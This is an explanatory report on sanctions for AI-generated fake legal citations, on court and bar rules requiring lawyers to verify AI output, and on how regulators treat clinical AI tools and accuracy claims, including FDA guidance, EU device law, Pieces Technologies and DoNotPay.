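Courts seem to give more weight to candour than to the kind of error. Elrod wrote that the *Fletcher* lawyer would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility. The *Fivehouse* order mentions a public defender who reported her own AI-generated citations, and the court simply let her file a corrected document. The lawyers in *Whiting* called the court's questions harassment and were already appealing other sanctions. They never said whether they had used AI, and the court did not find that they had.

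*Fivehouse* involved an experienced federal prosecutor defending a change to military health coverage. He testified that he had accidentally saved over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. But he still had more than a week before the deadline, and the judge did not believe him. The prosecutor had earlier told the court that the errors were clerical, without mentioning AI. According to news reports cited in the order, the Justice Department fired him the day after the hearing. The judge did not fine him because losing the job would cost him far more than the usual penalty.

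The judge in *Fivehouse* accepted that the prosecutor's legal arguments were valid. The brief therefore resembled the *Miranda* answer in the Stanford audit's scheme, because both reached a defensible conclusion but cited authorities that did not support it. The judge also wrote that research had found legal publishers' tools could regularly provide "fabricated authority" as of a year earlier. That research was the Stanford audit, whose tests were two years old by then, and many of the errors it found did not involve fabrication.

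Some penalties have become much heavier. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. By December, Bloomberg Law was reporting a $15,500 fine in Oregon and an order for an Illinois firm and one of its partners to pay a combined $59,500 to the law firm that had exposed their fake citations. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports an award that an expert called Canada's highest of this kind. The largest American sums usually cover the other side's legal fees, so they depend partly on how long the opponents spent exposing the error.

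But the increase is uneven. The fine in *Fletcher* was half the one in *Mata*, even though by 2026 no lawyer could plausibly claim ignorance of the problem.

Self-represented parties usually face smaller fines or none. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) describes this leniency in New York's state courts. But self-represented parties can still lose their case. Eight days before the *Mata* ruling, a Maine court dismissed a self-represented plaintiff's complaint over false material that included two invented cases, and ordered the plaintiff to pay the other side's fees.

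### Has any of this worked?

Several judges think the penalties have been too weak. In *Whiting* the court wrote that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate", and pointed to the continuous stream of new cases. Elrod said the problem is "getting worse—not better". The judge in *Fivehouse* urged courts to move from reprimands to more punitive sanctions.

The judges are right that fines haven't stopped the false citations, but the number might have been higher without the fines, because the use of AI was growing at the same time. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 80% of summer associates at law firms reported using AI on the job in 2025, and 96% in 2026. That increase is far too small to explain the rise in decisions, from about 70 before 2025 to about 640 in 2025. But the survey covers law students in summer jobs and doesn't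 measure how many court filings people drafted with AI.

Detection has probably improved. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and fee awards give opponents a financial reason to check every citation. Heavier penalties could therefore raise the number of known cases even while reducing the number of false citations.

Comparing lawyers with self-represented people removes some of these difficulties, because both groups gained access to better AI and faced more suspicious judges, while the fines fell mostly on lawyers. If fines had a strong effect, lawyers' share of the cases should have dropped. In October 2025 the database contained 114 American cases involving lawyers and 160 involving self-represented parties, so lawyers accounted for 42%. By June 2026 lawyers' cases had nearly quadrupled, to roughly 420, and those of self-represented people had grown only slightly faster,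 leaving lawyers' share at about 40%.

This comparison is crude. Lawyers may have taken up AI faster than the public did, which could hide an effect of the fines. But the comparison gives little evidence that penalties influenced lawyers much up to mid-2026.

Being caught doesn't always change a lawyer's behaviour. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample accounted for 12 of the 114 cases. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that a lawyer in *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, cited 23 fake cases, many of them after learning of the problem. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for an advocacy group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

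*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who corrected his false quotations by deleting the quotation marks but leaving the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. Stories like this come from a list of people who got caught, and a lawyer who paid a fine in 2024 and has checked every citation since would not appear on it again.

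The most encouraging evidence is the recent decline in cases. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. The database contained 712 cases at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, as they appear to, he has since added about 230 decisions from before 2026, increasing the total for those years by about a third. Another 86 decisions from the third quarter would bring it level with the first quarter's present total, though more first-quarter decisions may turn up too. The fourth-quarter figure is too recent to mean much.

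The timing also makes it doubtful that the heavy sanctions of March 2026 began the decline. Courts take months to deal with a false citation, and in both *Fletcher* and *Fivehouse* the sanction came about five months after the brief. Many of the second-quarter decisions must therefore concern briefs filed before *Whiting*. Earlier penalties and publicity could also have contributed to the decline.

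Fatigue could also explain some of the fall. Judges may now devote only a sentence to a false citation, or strike the brief without a written opinion, and those cases are harder to find. Charlotin told Bloomberg Law in December 2025 that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much".

### Why bigger fines may not be enough

If checking a brief properly takes three hours and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, skipping the check saves $900. With a $5,000 fine as the only penalty, the check pays for itself if there is at least an 18% chance that the brief contains an error that the court catches and punishes. With a $15,000 fine, the threshold falls to 6%.

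Most lawyers have much more to lose than the fine. The *Fivehouse* prosecutor lost his job, and the judge described his reputation as "in tatters". But a lawyer who believes the tool is reliable will put the chance of an error close to zero, so even a ruinous fine seems irrelevant. This may be a particular problem with Westlaw and Lexis products, because lawyers have trusted those names for decades. Making detection more certain, or showing lawyers the errors their own tools make, might persuade more of them to check than raising the fine again would.

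The same reasoning applies even more strongly to people without lawyers, because a sanction can't make people check for a problem they have never heard of. Macintosh Zheng points out that someone who doesn't know AI can invent cases has no reason to suspect a confidently worded, well-formatted list of them.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Charlotin's database could already support a better test than the one above. Researchers could add the date of each offending brief and count entries by that date, separately for lawyers and self-represented parties and for each type of error. If better models caused the decline, invented cases should fall in both groups. If fines caused it, invented cases should fall faster among lawyers, especially in courts that have recently imposed heavy fines. However, citation-checking software could also cause a faster fall among lawyers, who are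 more likely to have it.

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to make US courts report every AI-related sanction to their central administrative office. That would fill the gaps in the count but still miss false citations that nobody noticed.

To find false citations that no one has reported, researchers would have to check a random sample of filings from before and after the penalties increased. Software could test whether each case exists and whether each quotation appears in it, and lawyers could read a smaller sample for misdescribed holdings. If one brief in 200 contained an invented case or quotation, detecting a fall to one in 400 would take about 9,400 briefs from each period. Checking that many is feasible if the process is mostly automated, but very expensive if people have to read everything.

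Courts could test whether the risk of detection deters false citations by announcing random citation checks in some courthouses and not others, then comparing the filings. To learn what role retrieval-grounded tools play, judges could also ask a standard set of questions whenever they find a false citation: which product and version the lawyer used, whether it searched a legal database, and what the original output was. The *Farris* court asked whether the lawyer had used AI and how he had checked the brief. A copy of CoCounsel's first draft would have shown which errors were there before his six hours of editing.

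## What courts and bar regulators now ask of lawyers

The judges who punished lawyers for false citations mostly relied on duties that predate generative AI. Since 2023 many courts have added rules in response to AI, and these differ widely. Some require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, and others require them to promise that every cited authority exists. An advisory body in England has concluded that lawyers' written arguments need no AI declaration. Only some of the new rules clearly require a lawyer to check that a source supports the claim it is cited for.

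### Duties older than AI

Each US state sets its own rules of professional conduct, usually modelled on those of the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation. Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, which under an official comment includes understanding the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require lawyers to supervise junior colleagues and other staff, so a lawyer who hands AI work to a paralegal must still oversee it. Under the duty of candour in Rule 3.3, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of law to a court and must correct any false statement already made.

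Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs filings in civil cases in federal trial courts. A lawyer or unrepresented party who presents a document to the court certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule doesn't mention citations, but a lawyer who has not read a case can hardly have made a reasonable inquiry into whether it supports the argument.

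A lawyer who honestly believes an invented case is real has not knowingly lied, but may still have failed to make a reasonable inquiry. Federal appeals courts have taken a similar approach under their own powers. *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) compares spring 2026 decisions from the Sixth and Seventh Circuits and notes that neither court required a finding of bad faith.

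According to Berman (2026), in *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?*, the Sixth Circuit wrote in *Farris* that lawyers must verify "the citations and propositions they submit", whatever tool they use. This means checking both that each cited source exists and that it supports the proposition. The ruling leaves little room to argue that trusting a tool from Westlaw or Lexis was "reasonable", an argument the Stanford audit also weakened.

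### How much checking the ABA expects

On July 29, 2024, the ABA issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* lists California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania among the states whose bar regulators have issued their own guidance. The ABA's opinion is advisory, because state authorities and the courts, not the ABA, have the power to discipline lawyers.

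The opinion lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. The ABA's ethics committee wrote that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to reread them all if they have already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set and found them accurate.

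The smaller set would have to be fairly large to justify much confidence. If a lawyer checks 20 summaries and finds no errors, the tool's true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 summaries without an error, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

The committee was stricter about court filings. Before filing, lawyers must review the AI's output, including its analysis and citations, and correct misstatements of law, missing controlling authority and misleading arguments. This requires a support check, even for legal publishers' products. Lawyers could easily miss this distinction if they remember only that legal tools may need less checking.

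Experience is also a doubtful basis for trusting a tool when its errors are hard to notice, because a lawyer who overlooks answers that their cited sources don't support will remember the tool as reliable.

### Disclosure and certification in North America

In May 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas became one of the first judges to write a rule for AI. He began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against print reporters or traditional legal databases.

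His court's local rules of September 2024 instead require parties to disclose on a brief's first page that they prepared it with generative AI, and the judge can order them to identify the parts that AI helped prepare. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from the English advisory body, quotes this rule alongside a more demanding order from May 2025 by José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania. Anyone who uses generative AI for a filing in Arteaga's cases must disclose it, identify exactly which portions it generated, name the tool, explain how they used it, and certify that they have verified the accuracy of every citation.

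Florida has instead barred its local courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. Several of its judicial circuits had required filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy. In the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), the chief justice called those orders reasonable but wrote that they had created a "patchwork" of obligations. Since June 15, 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Florida's courts, lawyer or not, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

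Even an honest mistake appears to break the new promise about authorities, although judges can choose not to impose a penalty. Under another part of the same rule, signers vouch only "to the best of" their knowledge that there are good grounds for the document, but the promise about authorities has no such qualification. The court adopted the wording without consulting first and took comments until August 11, so the wording may still change.

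Canadian courts have used both approaches. In a notice updated in May 2024, the Federal Court of Canada asked parties to declare any AI-generated content in the documents they file. The same year, Ontario began requiring whoever signs a factum, or written argument, to certify that they are satisfied every authority listed in it is authentic. Decisions from commercial legal publishers are presumed authentic, so LexisNexis's guarantee that its linked citations lead to real cases would largely satisfy the Ontario rule. Either requirement may have changed since.

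### Australia's stricter and looser rules

The Supreme Court of New South Wales has gone furthest in limiting how lawyers may use AI. *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* (Williams, Roe and colleagues, 2026) explains that affidavits and witness statements must state that generative AI did not produce their content. Experts need the court's permission to use generative AI in a report. Lawyers may use it for written submissions, but must verify in the submissions themselves that all citations exist, are accurate and are relevant.

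The court also restricts the use of AI to check AI output. The wording reproduced in the Land and Environment Court of NSW's *Practice Note Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* bars lawyers from using a generative AI tool for this verification at all. In January 2025, shortly before its practice note took effect, the Supreme Court of NSW (2025) added the word "solely" to the rule, which seems to allow software to help as long as a person also checks.

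Chief Justice Bell defended the restrictions to critics in December 2024. "We simply can't have inaccuracy, and dare I say laziness, enter the profession," he said, according to Practice Source's *NSW Australia*. Wolters Kluwer's *Civil litigation practice and Gen AI* (2025) reports that he announced a review of the practice note a year later, but Williams and colleagues still described the same limits in September 2026.

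Victoria, South Australia and Western Australia do not require lawyers to disclose their use of AI in every case, but lawyers there must be ready to explain it if the court asks. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend keeping records of the tool, the prompts and the output.

Queensland focuses on who is responsible. The Supreme Court of Queensland's *Accuracy of References in Submissions* (2025) warns about non-existent sources and about AI rewording that nobody has checked properly. Other Queensland courts have adopted the direction, according to UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026). The state civil tribunal's version, QCAT's *Accuracy of references in submissions* (2025), requires a named lawyer, rather than just a named firm, to verify that references are accurate and relevant. This could help prevent failures like the one in *Lacey*, where neither of the two firms checked the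 citations.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), issued on April 16, applies to everyone who files documents, including people without lawyers. The person responsible for a document prepared with AI must have confirmed that its legal authorities "exist and support the proposition stated". The note requires disclosure of some uses of AI in evidence, such as summarising information that a witness relies on. For other documents, the court can ask for disclosure.

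### Which rules require a support check

The table shows the checks that each rule specifies for legal citations. The older duties still apply alongside all of them.

| Rule | Existence check | Support check |
|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas, September 2024 | No | No |
| Ontario, 2024 | Yes | No |
| New South Wales, February 2025 | Yes | Unclear: "accurate" and "relevant" |
| Judge Arteaga, May 2025 | Yes | Unclear: "verified as accurate" |
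| Federal Court of Australia, April 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Florida, June 2026 | Yes | Unclear: "accurately cited" |

The unclear wording could matter for errors like Lexis+ AI's citation of *Byrd v. State* for a camping law that the court struck down in that case. A lawyer who copied the answer into a brief would be citing a real case, with the right reference, about the right law, which could satisfy the rules in Florida and New South Wales if read literally. A judge might well decide that a lawyer does not "accurately" cite a case for a law it struck down, but the Federal Court of Australia's wording already settles the point.

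Even that wording doesn't mention whether an authority is still good law. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* supports the abortion standard it announced, but the Supreme Court has overruled it. A lawyer who cited it as current law would breach the older duties of competence and candour, or at least the duty to make a reasonable inquiry. The newer, narrower rules are dangerous because lawyers may treat them as a complete checklist.

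Some rules may also exempt the tools that lawyers trust most. Williams and colleagues point out that the New South Wales definition of generative AI excludes "dedicated legal research software". It is unclear whether that exclusion covers a product that searches a legal database and then writes an answer. If it does, a lawyer who drafts submissions with such a product can omit the verification statement that a ChatGPT user must include. The Federal Court of Australia avoids this problem by naming Harvey, a legal product, alongside ChatGPT. In England, members of the Civil Justice Council's working group disagreed about whether the group should consider AI research software at all. Judge Starr's instruction to check AI output against traditional databases has also become less useful, because Westlaw and Lexis now offer AI-written answers on the same platforms.

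### Are special rules necessary?

In its February 2026 consultation paper, the Civil Justice Council set out the case against special rules for lawyers. English lawyers already have a professional duty not to mislead the court or make arguments that are not properly arguable. Judges can respond to false material with public criticism, costs orders, referral to a regulator or, in the worst cases, contempt proceedings. The Council thought it enough for a document to name the lawyer who takes responsibility for it.

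It also expected disclosure to work badly. AI is becoming so common in legal software that lawyers may soon struggle to tell when they have used it. A declaration would raise questions about which uses count, and could delay cases while courts dealt with them. Naming the tool might suggest that the tool, rather than the lawyer, was responsible for the content.

The working group kept this view in its final report that October. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use in court documents* reports that the group rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use or identify their tools, but recommended a new practice direction. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that the direction would bring together the existing position on accuracy, responsibility and sanctions. Witnesses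 of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, because the evidence should be in their own words. Experts could use AI but would have to disclose enough for the other side to test their evidence. The body that writes the civil procedure rules still has to draft the direction.

Disclosure rules also burden honest lawyers most. A lawyer who asks AI for an outline and then reads every case must invite suspicion with a notice on the first page, while a careless lawyer may leave it off. The notices will also become less useful as AI use spreads, because judges can't use them to decide which briefs to check if nearly every brief carries one.

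One argument for specific rules is that existing duties have not stopped hundreds of American lawyers from filing false citations. A specific rule sets out what lawyers must check, and a breach of it is easier to prove than a failure to make a "reasonable" inquiry. Disclosing which passages AI wrote could also save judges and opponents work.

New rules are needed more for people without lawyers, who account for most of the known cases. They have no professional duties, and many don't know that AI can invent a case. The Council accepted that a declaration from them might at least alert the court, though they might ignore the requirement. Its working group later recommended urgent work on guidance for them. Florida's rule covers them, but they make the promise automatically by filing, so someone who has never read the rule will make it without knowing. A certificate that filers must read and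 sign, like Ontario's, is more likely to prompt a check.

Courts would probably do better to apply the Federal Court of Australia's wording to every filing, whether or not anyone used AI, than to require disclosure of AI use or say nothing. They would not have to define AI, and lawyers would have to make the check most likely to catch a misgrounded citation. This would add little work for careful lawyers, since they already owe the court that check.

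It is not known whether any of these rules has changed what people file. Florida's Supreme Court cited no study of how the circuits' orders had worked, and the Civil Justice Council's consultation paper cited none on the foreign rules it described. There may be no such study. Florida would be a good place to do one, because some circuits had disclosure orders before June 2026 and others apparently did not. The Federal Court of Australia plans to use the disclosures it receives when it reviews its practice note, but these will show how people say they used AI, not how many false citations they filed.

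### Rules for judges

Courts generally let judges use AI for support but not to decide cases. The English Courts and Tribunals Judiciary committed to this position on October 9, 2026, in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Canada's Federal Court has interim principles for its members, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*. Interim guidance circulated to US federal courts in July 2025 advised against delegating core judicial functions to AI and recommended verifying its output.

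The Supreme Court of Victoria's May 2026 guidelines are more specific. Judges may not use generative AI to make decisions, but may use court-approved tools to find and summarise case materials, prepare chronologies, help with legal research and proofread. These uses do not replace reading the evidence and submissions. A judge who follows the guidelines could still rely on an AI summary that states the opposite of a case's holding, so judges need to check AI output against its sources as much as lawyers need to check their briefs.

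## How regulators treat clinical tools and makers' accuracy claims

In the United States, software that advises doctors doesn't need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four conditions. One is that doctors can check the basis of a recommendation themselves, which gives makers a legal reason to cite sources. European law has no such exemption, and OpenEvidence left the EU and UK in April 2026. American officials have also acted against two companies over claims about how well their AI worked, though neither sold a research tool for professionals.

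### When advice counts as a medical device

Federal law defines a medical device by its purpose, so software intended to help diagnose or treat disease can be a device. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some software for health professionals from that definition, but only if it meets all four of the law's conditions. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exclusion and which products it intends to regulate.

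| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | Uses one blood glucose result | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Uses clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies | Uses information from unverifiable sources |
| Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Ranks treatment options for a doctor | Advises patients directly |
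| Lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation | Identifies the full study reports and how they match the patient | Ranks treatments without providing the full reports |

A tool that searches medical literature and answers doctors' typed questions should usually meet the first three. Many of its answers provide reference information, a function FDA lists as exempt. But a single product can combine exempt and regulated functions. If the same tool also interpreted chest X-rays, that function would be a device.

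The boundary is harder to draw for a tool that accepts any question. In one of FDA's examples, software uses a patient's symptoms, diagnosis and blood level of the heart drug digoxin to determine whether the drug is poisoning the patient, and indicates an antidote if the risk is high. FDA treats that software as a device because it directs treatment and the decision is urgent. A doctor could type the same details into a general question-answering tool. Under the statute, a tool's status depends on what its maker intends, so a label that rules out emergencies might keep the tool exempt even if some doctors ignored the label. FDA's guidance doesn't address this situation. It mentions AI only as a technique a maker might need to describe, and never mentions language models.

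A company that considers its software exempt doesn't have to ask the FDA to confirm the exemption, so outsiders often can't tell how the company has applied the conditions to its product.

### What FDA changed in 2026

FDA published its previous final guidance on clinical decision support software in September 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, thought the guidance added limits that Congress had not written. FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that FDA did not ask for public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size. They quote Commissioner Makary's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". FDA reissued the document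 on January 29 with a small correction.

The new version is more lenient toward software that gives only one recommendation. FDA still thinks that the law exempts software that offers options, and that software giving a specific directive doesn't meet the condition on recommendations. But the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

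This enforcement policy matters for question-answering tools, because many medical questions have one good answer and a tool shouldn't have to add worse ones to avoid regulation. But the policy is less secure than an exemption, because FDA could reverse it without a change in the law.

The agency also changed how it treats urgent decisions. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that urgency no longer counts under the condition on recommendations but still counts under the one on independent review. A doctor facing an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the evidence. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore avoid enforcement, while one that predicts trouble within 24 hours remains a regulated device.

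Lawyers disagree about how significant these changes are. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates "incremental". Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, partly because that same week FDA also withdrew its guidance on clinical evaluation of software. But that spring the agency rejected a petition from the company Harrison.ai to loosen the rules for AI devices, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026).

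### What the independent-review condition demands

Under the statute, the maker must intend for doctors to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends that makers state who the software is for and what patient information it uses, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data. For drug information, FDA wants makers to display the source prominently and keep it up to date, and suggests a direct link for interaction warnings.

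Two of FDA's examples show that a program's classification can depend on the information it provides about its sources. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient. The exempt program, which ranks cancer drugs, identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and shows which studies best match the patient. The other ranks treatments for depression but doesn't provide the full reports or show which studies match best. FDA classes it as a device, even though its users have enough time and training to assess the evidence.

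A tool that links to its sources may still be regulated as a medical device. In another example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its maker discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. FDA still classes the software as a device because doctors can't see which facts it took from the patient's record, whether the maker tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Makers of language-model tools could provide the first two fairly easily, but the third is difficult because even researchers who can inspect a model's internals struggle to explain why it gave a particular answer.

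The disclosure of patient data will matter more as these tools move into hospital record systems. In December 2026, OpenEvidence began offering American hospitals free integration with their electronic health records (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). A tool that takes facts from the record can give a well-cited answer that is wrong for the patient because, for example, a kidney test was missing.

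### A real citation that does not support the answer

Suppose a doctor asks a clinical tool whether a patient with severe kidney disease can take the full dose of a blood thinner. The tool's answer is yes, with a link to a real trial, but the trial excluded such patients. The patient's condition is stable, so the doctor has time to read the trial.

The tool probably still meets the independent-review condition, because the doctor can open the trial, find the exclusion and reject the advice. The statutory test is what the maker intended the software to enable, and one wrong answer doesn't disprove that intention. FDA's guidance sets no maximum error rate and no minimum share of claims that the sources must support.

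A stricter reading depends on the word "basis". If the model answered from its training and cited the trial only because it looked relevant, a doctor who read the trial would discover that it didn't support the advice, but would not be reviewing the tool's reason for giving that advice. A single case might be a malfunction, but if a product did this regularly, FDA would have a good argument that its citations don't let doctors review the basis for its recommendations.

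The lenient reading fits the statute's emphasis on intention, but the stricter one better serves the statute's purpose. FDA hasn't said in its guidance which one applies. For now, a maker can probably satisfy the condition by giving doctors sources they can open and clearly explaining how the tool uses them, even if some of those sources turn out not to support the tool's statements.

The condition also assumes that doctors who can review the evidence will do so effectively. The doctors Chanda and colleagues tested often did not when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer. FDA accounts for automation bias mainly by asking how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. A doctor with three minutes between patients may have as little time to read a trial as one treating an emergency, but under the guidance, the first doctor's decision would not usually count as time-critical.

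FDA already notes in its guidance that some developers may need to run usability tests to check whether their software meets the condition. These tests could include real citations that do not support the software's recommendations and record how many doctors notice. They should also include omissions, because FDA's definition of automation bias includes failing to act when the software gives no prompt. A doctor cannot review the basis for a recommendation that the software never made, and most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions.

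### Device law in the EU and UK

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation puts software in at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, if its maker intends it to provide information for decisions about diagnosing or treating patients. This applies even if a doctor can check the software's sources. An independent body must assess the software before the company can sell it, and the class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A program that only searches a library and returns documents is generally not a medical device.

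A tool that recommends a treatment and links to every study it cites might therefore need no approval in the United States but require an outside assessment in the European Union.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI devices that need an outside assessment. In spring 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to defer key obligations and clarify how the Act overlaps with other product laws, according to Arnold & Porter's June *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that manufacturers will have more time but must still comply with both laws.

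Great Britain regulates devices under its own rules from 2002, and the AI Act does not apply there. Those rules put much decision-support software in the lowest risk class, where makers can certify compliance themselves. The government has published draft amendments that Morgan Lewis describes as the biggest overhaul of pre-market rules in years, so a company entering the market in 2026 could not be sure which requirements it would soon face.

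### Why OpenEvidence left

OpenEvidence withdrew from the UK and EU. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* credits the news to the health technology site HIStalk on April 28, 2026. In a notice reproduced in a Spanish-language post also titled *OpenEvidence*, the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty" over AI in both markets and named the AI Act among other rules. Its terms still excluded both markets on November 4, according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence outside the US* (2026). iatroX sells a competing British product, but anyone can check the terms.

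The notice doesn't identify a requirement that OpenEvidence could not meet, and no regulator is known to have ordered it to leave. The AI Act alone can't explain the British withdrawal, and the company did not return to the EU after negotiators agreed to delay the Act's duties. Ordinary device law may have been the bigger obstacle, since it already applied and would probably have required an outside assessment of at least some of the product's functions. That is a guess, and the cost of complying in markets that brought in little revenue could explain the decision equally well.

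Some companies can evidently comply. DR.INFO, a similar tool from the German company Synduct, is sold in Europe as a certified medical device, according to iatroX's *DR.INFO vs OpenEvidence (2026)*. Certification doesn't show that DR.INFO is more accurate than OpenEvidence, and none of the large 2026 comparisons tested DR.INFO.

European doctors may have lost a useful tool. Nobody seems to have measured what they did instead, but strict rules for specialist tools can push doctors toward chatbots that fall outside device law because their makers don't market them for clinical use. If European doctors switched to general-purpose models, the NYU results suggest they got better answers, while NOHARM suggests they took on a higher risk of severe errors. OpenEvidence has meanwhile expanded elsewhere. Landi (2026), in *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access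 to AI*, reports that it announced a partnership with Anthropic in September to reach doctors in poorer countries in Africa and Asia.

### Pieces Technologies and a rate of one in 100,000

Advertising law can apply whether or not a product is a medical device. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product. The company's advertising raised the same problem as the legal publishers' promises, although its product did not answer questions from medical literature.

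Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one per 100,000, which is the same number. Paxton's office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

A hospital could hardly have checked Pieces' accuracy claims. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe hallucination, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding any. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. If Pieces calculated its rate per sentence or per fact rather than per summary, the same figure would allow many more flawed summaries.

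The disclosure terms address this ambiguity. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must define the metric and explain how it calculated the result. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) quotes a clause that lets the company hire an independent auditor instead, although National Law Review treats the auditor as a requirement. Pieces must also warn customers about known or reasonably knowable risks, and about misuses that make errors more likely. The company told HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years, but that the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

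Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. The company denied wrongdoing, said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. No court ruled on the facts and the state did not publish its own error rate, so the settlement does not establish how often the product hallucinated. It does offer a good model for disclosure. Under similar terms, LexisNexis would have had to explain "hallucination-free" in the same advertisement that used the phrase.

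### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

A week after the Texas announcement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national law against deceptive advertising, announced a case against DoNotPay. The company had promoted its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and had not hired or retained any attorneys. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The order, which the FTC finalised in February 2025, bars the company from claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer.

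DoNotPay sold consumers help with tasks such as disputing parking tickets and writing legal demands. Consumers are much less able than lawyers to spot a bad document, so the case is weak evidence about the accuracy of Westlaw or Lexis. The legal principle that a company needs evidence for a performance claim before advertising it applies more readily to those products.

A search in December 2026 found no later case in which the FTC or a state penalised the maker of a retrieval-grounded legal or clinical tool over its accuracy claims.

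### Could an injured patient or client sue the maker?

The same search found no malpractice or product-liability judgment over an answer from one of these tools. It could have missed a recent lawsuit or a private settlement, and few injured people would know that a tool was involved.

Makers try to limit their liability through their terms. DynaMed (2025), which publishes a clinical reference work with an AI feature, disclaims liability for the AI's output and says users rely on it at their own risk. On its website in 2025, OpenEvidence called itself an "experimental technology demonstrator" that doesn't provide medical advice. That description is hard to reconcile with the fact that hospitals can now build the product into their record systems. Such terms may protect a maker against claims by doctors who accepted them, but patients never agreed to them.

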